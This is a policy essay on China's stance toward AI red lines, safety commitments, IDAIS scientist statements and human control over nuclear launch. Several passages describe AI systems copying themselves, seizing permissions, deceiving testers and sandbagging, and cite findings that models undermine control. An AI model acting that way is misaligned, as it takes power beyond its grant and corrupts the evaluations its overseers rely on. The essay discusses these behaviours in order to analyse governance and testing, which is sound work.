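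Brian Tse, who leads Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, argued for red lines in the Seoul ministers' session, though not on the Chinese government's behalf. He proposed a three-part system. Countries would first agree on intolerable risks, drawing partly on the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had recently endorsed at a dialogue in Beijing. A network of testers in every major centre of AI development would then look for early signs that a model was approaching a red line. If a model crossed an agreed threshold, it would trigger a prepared response, which might require more research and human oversight until developers had proved the system safe.

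Unlike the ministers' statement, Tse's plan included a consequence. It would also be partly verifiable, since the testers would form an international network, and Tse pointed out that state-backed Chinese laboratories were already testing models for some risks. But the plan did not settle whether testers from one country would ever be able to examine a rival country's unreleased models, which was the hardest question.

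### What Chinese companies promised

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models, was the only Chinese company among them. More organisations joined over the following months, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

These commitments go further than either government text. Each company promised to define thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, with advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. It also promised to explain how it would keep the risks below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep them there. A Chinese company publicly accepted this restraint on development, although the Chinese government did not sign the summit's milder ministerial statement.

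Zhipu's signature is debatable evidence of Beijing's position. A prominent Chinese company would be unlikely to make such a promise abroad if it expected the authorities to object, which suggests that they at least tolerated it. But the promise applies only to Zhipu, and it is fragile because it is voluntary and not conditional on competitors' restraint. If Zhipu alone abandoned a dangerous model, its Chinese and American competitors could build a similar one, so Zhipu would be at a disadvantage and the risk would remain. Zhipu also sets its own thresholds, and it could set them so high that no model it is likely to build would reach them.

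The companies were supposed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Zhipu and several other signatories had not done so when the summit opened. In March 2025, the American evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind, none of them Chinese.

That July, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than Zhipu, published a Chinese framework with a rule about stopping. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, produced with Concordia AI, sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green-zone models with routine monitoring. Yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and tighter control over who can use them, and for red-zone models developers should suspend development, deployment or both. When the laboratory tested leading models, it placed all of them in the green or yellow zone. Researchers inside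 China's state system were thus willing to put a stopping rule in writing, but the framework does not oblige any company to follow it.

Far more Chinese companies joined a domestic pledge. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a set of AI safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close links to the government. They promised to set up safety teams and have testers try to make their models misbehave. They also promised to protect data, be more open about their models and support research on frontier risks. Most of these commitments would be familiar to a Western safety team. But unlike the Seoul commitments, the pledge does not require a company to give up a model if it finds a risk it cannot contain.

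Such a clause may matter less in China than it would in the United States. Since 2023 Chinese regulations have required companies to undergo a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, so the authorities already have a way to hold back a release. They have used this power mainly to control content. If Xi decided on a slowdown, the government could probably impose it on Chinese companies even if they had promised nothing. An American government would still need some way to check that the order also applied to military and unreleased models.

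## Red lines endorsed by Chinese scientists, 2023–2026

Several of China's best-known AI researchers have endorsed rules for stopping dangerous AI work, though their government has not adopted those rules. They did this mainly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, co-founded the series in October 2023. The other founders were Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua colleague and former president of the internet company Baidu, and two Western computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The group had met five times by April 2026.

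### Who signed

Twenty-five people who work in China signed at least one of the first four statements, according to IDAIS's published lists. In the table, D stands for Ditchley Park, near Oxford (October 2023), B for Beijing (March 2024), V for Venice (September 2024) and S for Shanghai (July 2025).

| Institution | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Andrew Yao, dean of its computer science institute and AI college (D, B, V, S); Zhang Ya-Qin, dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research (D, B, S); Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College (B, V, S) |
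| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads | He Tianxing (V, S) and Xu Wei (S), principal investigators who also teach at Tsinghua |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman (D, B, V); Huang Tiejun, chairman (B); Wang Zhongyuan, director (B, V) |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi, director of its centre for AI ethics and governance (D, B, V) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Lu Chaochao (V, S), Yang Chao (V) and Fu Jie (S), research scientists |
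| Peking and Fudan universities | Yang Yaodong of Peking (B, V); Gao Qiqi (S) and Pan Xudong (S) of Fudan |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Wei Kai, director of its AI institute (S); Hu Naying, of the same institute (S) |
| Companies | Zhang Peng, chief executive (B), and Tang Jie, chief scientist (V), of Zhipu; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance (B); Zhu Yibo, co-founder of StepFun (S); Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI (B, S); Edward Tian, investor and chairman of AsiaInfo (B) |
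| Others | Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs (B, V, S); Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI (S) |

The Chinese signatories numbered four at Ditchley Park, 13 in Beijing, 11 in Venice and 15 in Shanghai. The two from CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, are the closest to the government. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, appears on any of the four signatory lists. The signatories therefore represent elite universities and state-backed laboratories much better than the companies that would have to slow down.

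### The first statement

The scientists published their first statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, has the text in English and Chinese. The signatories asked governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and define red lines. If a system crossed a line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Before releasing a system, and also during training for the most advanced models, developers would have to satisfy regulators that it would not cross a line.

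The last demand would in effect restrain development, because an unsatisfied regulator could presumably stop a training run. The warning to Chinese readers was stronger than the one in English. The English version says that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, whereas the Chinese version says that it will.

The signatories did not specify any red lines, and their shutdown rule would be almost impossible to apply to a model that anyone can download. They wanted governments to register open-source copies too, which would help locate some of them. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced less than two weeks earlier, had encouraged developers to release AI as open source.

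### The five Beijing red lines

IDAIS met in Beijing in March 2024, and its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The signatories put off deciding how to test whether a system has crossed these lines, so most of the tests described here are illustrations or come from later research.

**Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". An AI agent with access to a company's cloud account would cross this line if it could rent a server, transfer its own files there and start a second copy without asking anyone. Testers can give an agent that opportunity on a closed network and then look for a working copy on another machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026),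 a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses a similar definition and includes a scenario in which the model is under constant threat of termination.

The red line on self-improvement is harder to judge because it also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability. If AI agents designed and trained a laboratory's next model and a manager only approved the plan, the agents would have human approval but hardly any human assistance, and the signatories required both. Read strictly, the line would prohibit fully automated AI research even when the company wants it, which would make it the most burdensome of the five.

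**Power-seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". An agent tidying a company's files, for example, might give itself administrator rights and keep them after finishing the job. Testers could offer an agent money or permissions it does not need and count how often it takes them. They would first have to agree on how much power counts as undue, since an agent that manages a company's servers needs considerable power to do its job.

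**Help with weapons of mass destruction.** No AI system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The most direct test is a controlled trial in which one group of non-experts uses the model to plan a harmless laboratory task similar to weapons work, and another group uses only the internet. If the first group does much better, the model is providing dangerous help. Such trials are slow, so testers also use substitutes. For example, Shanghai AI Laboratory checks whether models can find mistakes in laboratory protocols and whether they refuse to answer hazardous questions.

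**Cyberattacks.** The signatories said that no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". They did not say how large a loss must be to count as serious. Testers can build an isolated replica of a company's network and see whether the model can break in and take control without human help.

**Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other four lines. This rule protects the rest, since a model that hides its abilities can pass any of the tests above. Testers can look for deliberate underperformance by telling a model that a high score will lead to restrictions and comparing the result with its usual score, but a model that is good enough at deception would pass this test too. Developers could also create a deceptive model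 by accident. Liu and colleagues found that models became dishonest on unrelated subjects when flawed examples made up only 1–5% of the data.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit capabilities, so a model could cross them in a laboratory without harming anyone. Enforcing them would require tests during development, because inspecting only released products would be too late. The red line on power-seeking prohibits only actions, so a developer could build a system capable of seizing power without crossing it.

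The signatories wanted governments to register large training runs, and they placed the burden of proof on developers. They also proposed that countries gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that their regulations met common standards. Chinese signatories thus endorsed a trade sanction. Their government strongly opposes Western trade restrictions on technology, but its stated objection is to unilateral measures, and this one would be multilateral.

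### What the scientists asked for on verification

The Venice meeting in September 2024 dealt with how to verify that developers and states were respecting the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) adds early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the system is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer released the model or trained it further.

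The scientists first wanted governments to be able to check what developers told them, with outside auditors given access to staff, systems and records. In future, the same methods might let one state check another's claims, including its declarations of large training runs. The signatories presented independent audits, software that keeps a tamper-resistant record and mechanisms built into AI chips as subjects for research. Chinese and Western experts therefore agreed in 2024 that verification between states was worth developing but not ready for use.

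In the longer term, they wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. They also asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over AI capabilities, which assumes the competition will continue.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists focused on evidence that existing systems sometimes deceive their makers and undermine attempts to control them. They called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The Shanghai AI Laboratory helped host the meeting. Its director, Zhou Bowen, attended but is not listed as a signatory, though two of the laboratory's researchers are.

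### London: a line comes close

At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, the scientists shifted their focus from AI acting on its own to its use by terrorists and criminals. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed again. The full statement, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), warns that some frontier systems can now carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The signatories expected groups with minimal resources to obtain some state-level hacking capabilities within a year. In biology, they cited controlled studies in which models substantially improved people's virology protocols compared with internet access alone.

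If they were right, at least one system had come very close to the Beijing line on cyberattacks, and may have crossed it. Under the Ditchley Park rule, its operators would then have had to shut down every copy. The London signatories asked for much milder measures. Governments and developers would agree on capability thresholds that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. Defenders would get early access so they could repair their systems, and developers would check the identity of anyone who wanted to use the most dangerous capabilities.

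Once a dangerous capability was close, the scientists proposed managing access to it. There are good reasons for this change. Models that find security flaws for attackers also find them for defenders, and shutting down one company's model would not help much if a competitor had a similar one. But the change matters for anyone who hopes that red lines will lead to a slowdown, because a company that delays a release by three months can spend those months training its next model.

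The London signatories were stricter in other respects. They wanted the thresholds in a legal compact rather than voluntary promises, and they gave the United States and China particular responsibility for coordination. However, they asked each leading jurisdiction to develop its own evaluation capacity. Evaluations by the United States and China of their own models would give neither government much reason to trust the other.

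### Two public appeals in 2025

Chinese scientists also signed two broader appeals in the autumn of 2025. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to agree on verifiable red lines with strong enforcement by the end of 2026, a deadline governments were almost certain to miss. Its organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, count more than 300 prominent supporters. At least four are leading Chinese experts: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) signed as organisations.

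The supporters did not commit to any particular line. The organisers' examples include restraints on use, such as never letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and restraints on development, such as never building a system that can replicate without authorisation. A government might accept only the restraints on use, so general support for red lines is weak evidence of willingness to limit development.

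The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a conditional ban proposed on 22 October, is more demanding. At least three prominent Chinese figures signed it. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, and the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* names Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai.

Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covers eight leading AI developers, and Zhang Peng of Z.ai was the only one of their chief executives to sign. Some staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. The institute found no signatories from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Meta or xAI. A ban on superintelligence would probably stop the leading American developers before it stopped Z.ai, so commercial interest may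 have made Zhang's decision easier, but DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the same position.

The two appeals could lead to different results. A model that outperforms every human expert but never copies itself, refuses to help with weapons and answers its testers honestly might respect every red line and still be what the October signatories wanted to prohibit. Russell, who signed both appeals, denied that the second was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). His description plays down the wording, which is plainly a prohibition with conditions for lifting it. But neither appeal asks companies to improve today's models more slowly.

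Zeng Yi has come closer to recommending a slowdown. In an interview with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, Zeng argued that with superintelligence it is better to "slow down a bit" and build a foundation for safety than to seek quick success. He also said that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence. *Superintelligence development* (China Daily, February 2026) includes excerpts in English, with a note that the views are not necessarily the newspaper's own. Zeng did not propose a pace or say whether China should slow down before the United States did.

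### From red lines to thresholds in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI went furthest in turning these principles into a procedure. In their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025, they told developers to suspend work on models in the red zone. The framework's links to IDAIS are fairly easy to trace. The Venice signatories had written that models below early-warning thresholds need "only limited testing and evaluation". Three months later, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a "yellow line" below which models would need "only basic testing and evaluation". The laboratory adopted both the yellow line and the paper's "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety and capability should advance together, like a 45-degree line on a graph. Lu Chaochao, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, is also an author of the laboratory's 2026 risk report.

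Taken literally, the 45-degree rule would require developers to slow their work on capabilities whenever safety fell behind. To apply it, they would need a way to measure safety and capabilities on the same scale, which nobody has.

The framework defines a red line as an intolerable threshold and a yellow line as an early-warning indicator. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) explains that evaluators consider where a system operates, who or what might cause harm, and which capabilities would enable it. For example, a model that is good at hacking is less dangerous on an isolated computer than in an agent with internet access and a malicious user.

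In the cyberattack tests, for example, Liu and colleagues define an autonomous attack as one in which the model analyses a vulnerability and produces a working exploit, code that takes advantage of it, on its own. They selected 13 models for the 2026 report, including systems from Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One set of tests requires the model to break into a server and find hidden text. Models quickly solved challenges of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering. They also tended to succeed at the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their mistakes. To test complete attacks, the laboratory expanded its benchmark to 32 simulated environments.

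Those results would suggest that the red line was still far off, but the laboratory stopped testing on 31 January 2026. Less than three months later, the London signatories warned that frontier systems could exploit flaws in the world's most carefully checked software. Even if the laboratory's results were accurate in January, they would have badly misled a developer who relied on them in April. Thresholds can support a slowdown only if testers see new models early and keep making the tests harder.

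Testers can also disagree about what counts as crossing a line. Researchers at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that some existing models could replicate themselves, whereas Shanghai AI Laboratory concluded in July 2025 that no recent frontier model had crossed any of its red lines.

Numerical thresholds are easier to check, but they are not necessarily strict. The American company xAI requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). An outsider with access to the model and the questions could verify both limits, but a model that lies 40% of the time would pass the MASK limit. As of November 2025, the institute had found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud,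 so there were no comparable thresholds to check. Z.ai's chief executive had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

### How much reached official texts

Some of the scientists' concerns later appeared in government-backed documents. Six months after the Beijing meeting, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). The possible future risks it lists include AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and seeks power, which closely matches the first two Beijing red lines. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added preventing loss of control as a guiding principle. Both versions recommend safeguards to developers and users, but neither sets a level of capability at which a developer must stop training.

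Industry commitments changed in a similar way. On 26 July 2025, the day after the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai ended, CAICT joined Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others in publishing new commitments for Chinese AI companies. These added frontier risks and international cooperation to the pledge that 17 companies had signed in December 2024, according to Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). Two CAICT officials had signed the IDAIS statement that week.

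A year later, Xi used similar language at the World AI Conference in July 2026, saying that with AI advancing so quickly, governments must constantly refine measures "to forestall loss of control" (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert commentary from Stanford University, describes this as Xi's first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI specifically.

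Chinese officials have adopted much of the scientists' description of the danger, but not their most demanding remedies. None of these official texts requires a developer to shut down every copy of a system that crosses a red line or to prove a model safe before training it further, and none provides for international audits.

It is also hard to tell how much of the official language came from the scientists. Xi's initiative, released in October 2023 before the first IDAIS statement, already called for AI to remain under human control. Chinese leaders have their own reasons to dislike technology they cannot control.

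### Do the scientists speak for the state?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, presents statements by Chinese officials and prominent experts together as evidence that China wants to coordinate. There is a reasonable case for this reading, because the signatories have good access to policymakers. After the 2024 Beijing meeting, they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. They met officials and technology executives again in Shanghai. Xue Lan became chair of the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance in 2019, and Fu Ying spent decades in the foreign service.

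Xue, Yao and others have also kept their positions after years of signing such statements. Several of them helped to create the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the association pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. An executive vice-mayor of Shanghai and the head of a centre under the state planning commission spoke at the association's session at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. In April 2026 Xue went to the US Capitol to warn about existential risk at an event chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders (Tsinghua I-AIIG, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Someone in Xue's position would be unlikely to do that if the authorities seriously objected.

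But the government gives up little by tolerating the statements, which make China look responsible abroad and don't oblige the government to do anything. The organisers, who had an interest in a good reception, reported that officials were enthusiastic but did not name them or say what they liked. The officials may have welcomed the call for international cooperation and ignored the shutdown rule. The experts are also careful about whom they represent. Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou Bowen and Tse served in their "individual capacities" on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on AI safety research.

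Officials may also mean something different by control. DigiChina's commentary doubts that China's leaders share the international safety community's concern about AI systems pursuing goals of their own. The day before Xi's speech, an essay in the party's main theoretical journal defined human control more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power. A government with that view could respond to "loss of control" by supervising what chatbots tell people and how companies use them, without limiting the most capable models.

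The sceptical reading is stronger about a slowdown. The scientists' statements make it more likely that Chinese leaders have heard a serious account of the danger, and China now has people who could help write and test a red-line agreement. But the statements are much weaker evidence of what Xi would give up for one. Chinese experts also disagree with each other. When Americans called for a slowdown in autumn 2026, the advisers quoted in Chinese state media rejected it.

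## Human control over nuclear launch: the Biden–Xi statement and the votes after it, 2023–2026

In November 2024, Xi Jinping, who unlike scientists can commit the Chinese state to a red line, met Joe Biden in Lima and agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not previously endorsed a limit on AI at such a high level. It may also have given up less by accepting this limit than any earlier one.

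Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of sensors, communications and people that a state's nuclear forces rely on. AI could be used in this network for early warning, by judging whether a radar signal is a missile, or for decision support, by estimating an enemy's intentions and ranking possible responses. It could also give the launch order itself. A restriction on the launch decision would be the narrowest of the three, because launching is a single act that a leader can reserve for humans without removing any software. Warning and planning go on constantly in many separate systems, so a rule about them would have to define how much machine help is too much. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that nuclear states are consistently reluctant to disclose anything about these systems.

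### From Woodside to Lima

The Western nuclear powers committed themselves first. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the American government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes a similar British and French policy of keeping "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Because these promises include "informing" a decision, they cover early warning and decision support as well as the launch order.

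China had not promised to keep nuclear launch under human control when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that the two leaders would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. They announced no such pledge, but agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of AI. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), they also agreed to resume high-level military contacts, which had lapsed in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

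On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western commitment. On 14 May, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for the talks promised at Woodside. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The meeting produced no joint text. In July, China suspended its arms control talks with the United States in protest at arms sales to Taiwan.

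China's delay probably had more to do with its dislike of nuclear negotiations with a better-armed rival than with any wish to let AI control nuclear launches. The delay still matters for the prospects of an AI slowdown. If the two governments needed a year to agree on one sentence that neither had much reason to oppose, they would need far longer to agree on limits that required sacrifices, and frontier models now improve substantially within months.

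### Two accounts of one meeting

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They did not issue a joint statement, but each government published its own readout. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces both. The table lists everything the two governments said the leaders agreed on about AI.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
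|---|---|---|
| Earlier talks | Builds on "a candid and constructive dialogue on AI" | The two sides "have had candid and constructive dialogue on AI" |
| UN resolutions | Each co-sponsored the other's | Each co-sponsored the other's |
| Risk and safety | The leaders affirmed the need to "address the risks of AI systems" and "improve AI safety" | Nothing |
| Cooperation | Need to improve international cooperation and promote "AI for good for all" | Need to enhance international cooperation and promote "AI for good and for all" |
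| Nuclear weapons | They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | They "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Military AI | They stressed the need to weigh the risks carefully and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing |

The U.S. and Chinese sentences on nuclear weapons differ by one verb, so both governments clearly support the commitment. But it is modest even as a political promise, because the leaders affirmed a "need" without saying that either country would do or refrain from anything. Neither sentence mentions AI, and only the surrounding paragraph makes the connection.

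Xi is unlikely to have refused to discuss AI risk or military restraint, despite the two blank cells. The phrase about developing military AI prudently and responsibly comes almost word for word from China's own 2021 position paper, and China had accepted at Bletchley that frontier AI could be catastrophic. The foreign ministry's spokesperson also published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) the next day to share more of what the leaders had discussed, so the readout was not Beijing's only account. The blank cells more likely reflect Beijing's wish to emphasise cooperation and the benefits of AI.

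According to the Chinese readout, the red lines Xi set out in Lima were four matters on which the United States must not challenge China: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. He also criticised the American policy of "small yard, high fences", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of advanced technologies. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden replied in effect that the controls would stay. The two leaders could therefore agree about nuclear launch without making progress on chips.

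Xi's fourth red line, China's right to development, makes it harder to build on the Lima statement towards an AI slowdown. Limits on frontier AI would directly affect China's development, and Xi had just told Biden that this right was not negotiable. He could still accept such limits as China's own choice or as a bargain between equals, but an American demand for them would conflict with the red line from the start.

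### What the sentence leaves out

Suppose an AI system monitors a country's early-warning satellites during a crisis. It detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, only about 9% of alarms are genuine. A president with a few minutes to respond might trust the system because of its 99% detection rate and launch against a country that has not attacked. This would still be consistent with what the United States and China agreed in Lima, because a human would have made the decision.

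These figures are only an illustration, but the danger is familiar. The RSIS commentary points out that little real data exists for training or testing such systems, so a model that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the training data to make the model ignore certain threats. Because a machine's recommendation can look more objective than a person's, operators under pressure may rely on it too much. Leaving the final decision to a human offers limited protection if software has shaped all the information that person receives.

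Decision support raises the same difficulty, though less obviously. A leader could choose freely among three options shown by an AI system that had left out a fourth, such as waiting for a second radar to confirm the attack.

The Lima statement also does not cover conventional weapons, including the autonomous weapons on which China had been abstaining at the UN. The boundary between conventional and nuclear systems is not always clear. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns about American plans to integrate conventional and nuclear command networks. If the networks share computers, one country might hack the other's network to disrupt a conventional operation, and the victim might mistake this for an attack on its nuclear forces. An AI agent could do the hacking without anyone having decided to threaten a nuclear weapon.

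Neither readout provides for verification, so each government has to rely on the other's word. It is hard to see how verification would work. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person or a program sends the launch order. An inspector would have to examine some of the most secret software a state has, and the state could change it after the inspection.

Neither readout specifies when a human must make "the decision to use nuclear weapons", so neither rules out a system that a leader switches on in a crisis and that then launches by itself if the capital is destroyed. A human would have made a decision, but perhaps hours before the launch and without knowing what would happen. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for this purpose, known as Perimeter.

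### Three summits on military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) tested how much further China would go. Governments had mostly discussed military AI in terms of autonomous weapons until 2023, when, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, they began paying more attention to the wider subject. At the first summit, held in The Hague that February, China and the United States both endorsed the "Call to Action", a short, non-binding appeal for responsible use that did not limit any weapon.

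The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a longer "Blueprint for Action". One paragraph calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The Western nuclear powers use this same wording, including the word "informing". The United States endorsed the blueprint, but China did not.

Two months later, Xi accepted human control over "the decision to use" nuclear weapons. The difference between this wording and the blueprint's suggests that China was willing to reserve the launch decision for humans but not to make promises about early warning and decision support. That would fit a military that expects AI to be useful in both. But the blueprint covered many other subjects, and China did not publicly blame the nuclear paragraph for its refusal. It may instead have objected to a text that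 American allies had largely shaped. The bilateral meeting also gave Xi equal standing with Biden, which joining a list of some 60 countries would not have done.

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the final text of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it at first, according to *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026). The number later rose to 40, compared with more than 60 for Seoul's blueprint and more than 50 for the appeal from The Hague, according to RSIS's assessment of the summit (2026). In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), delegates said that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign.

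China had thus endorsed one of the three texts, and the United States two. China's position had hardened between 2023 and 2024, but in 2026 the United States and most of the countries present also refused to endorse the text.

### The General Assembly vote of 2025

In 2025 Mexico proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, after a committee vote of 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against.

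In its first operative paragraph, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. This covers far more than the Lima statement did. AI could still be used in early warning, but humans would have to supervise it. The Assembly also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other countries how they carry out those policies.

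| Text | What humans must control | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Lima readouts, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Abstained | Voted against |

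The General Assembly approvingly noted the statement that China and the United States had affirmed in Lima, and urged other states to make "similar explicit declarations". This was the first UN resolution to build on the statement, and neither China nor the United States voted for it.

China explained its vote in committee, and RSIS describes its reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those powers had two main objections. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves. Britain, France and the United States complained that the text left out the ways AI could improve nuclear command. Either objection would suit China, the Western one if it wants to use AI in early warning and Russia's if it prefers to deal with Washington directly.

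A country could accept human control over nuclear launch and still abstain, as India did. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), a transcript of the debate, India's delegate said that humans would make any Indian decision to use nuclear weapons. India abstained because it thought that AI could have positive effects in nuclear command and that governments did not yet agree on the basic concepts. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, also abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt regretted that Mexico had weakened its draft in search of agreement and that the nuclear states had "still elected to turn their back".

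Reaching Critical Will records that members voted separately on a paragraph about the technical failings of AI and on the decision to discuss the subject again in 2026. They did not vote separately on the demand for human control. The states that asked for separate votes (the United States, Britain, France and Russia) evidently did not want to be seen opposing that demand. This is not evidence about China in particular.

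China might also have abstained because publishing a policy on AI in nuclear command would reveal something about a system it keeps secret. Secrecy helps a country with a smaller arsenal protect its weapons from a first strike. Pakistan raised a milder version of this point, arguing that nuclear states differ in how much they disclose. China's relationship with Washington was also poor. In the same committee, the American delegate accused China of "opaquely" carrying out the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War.

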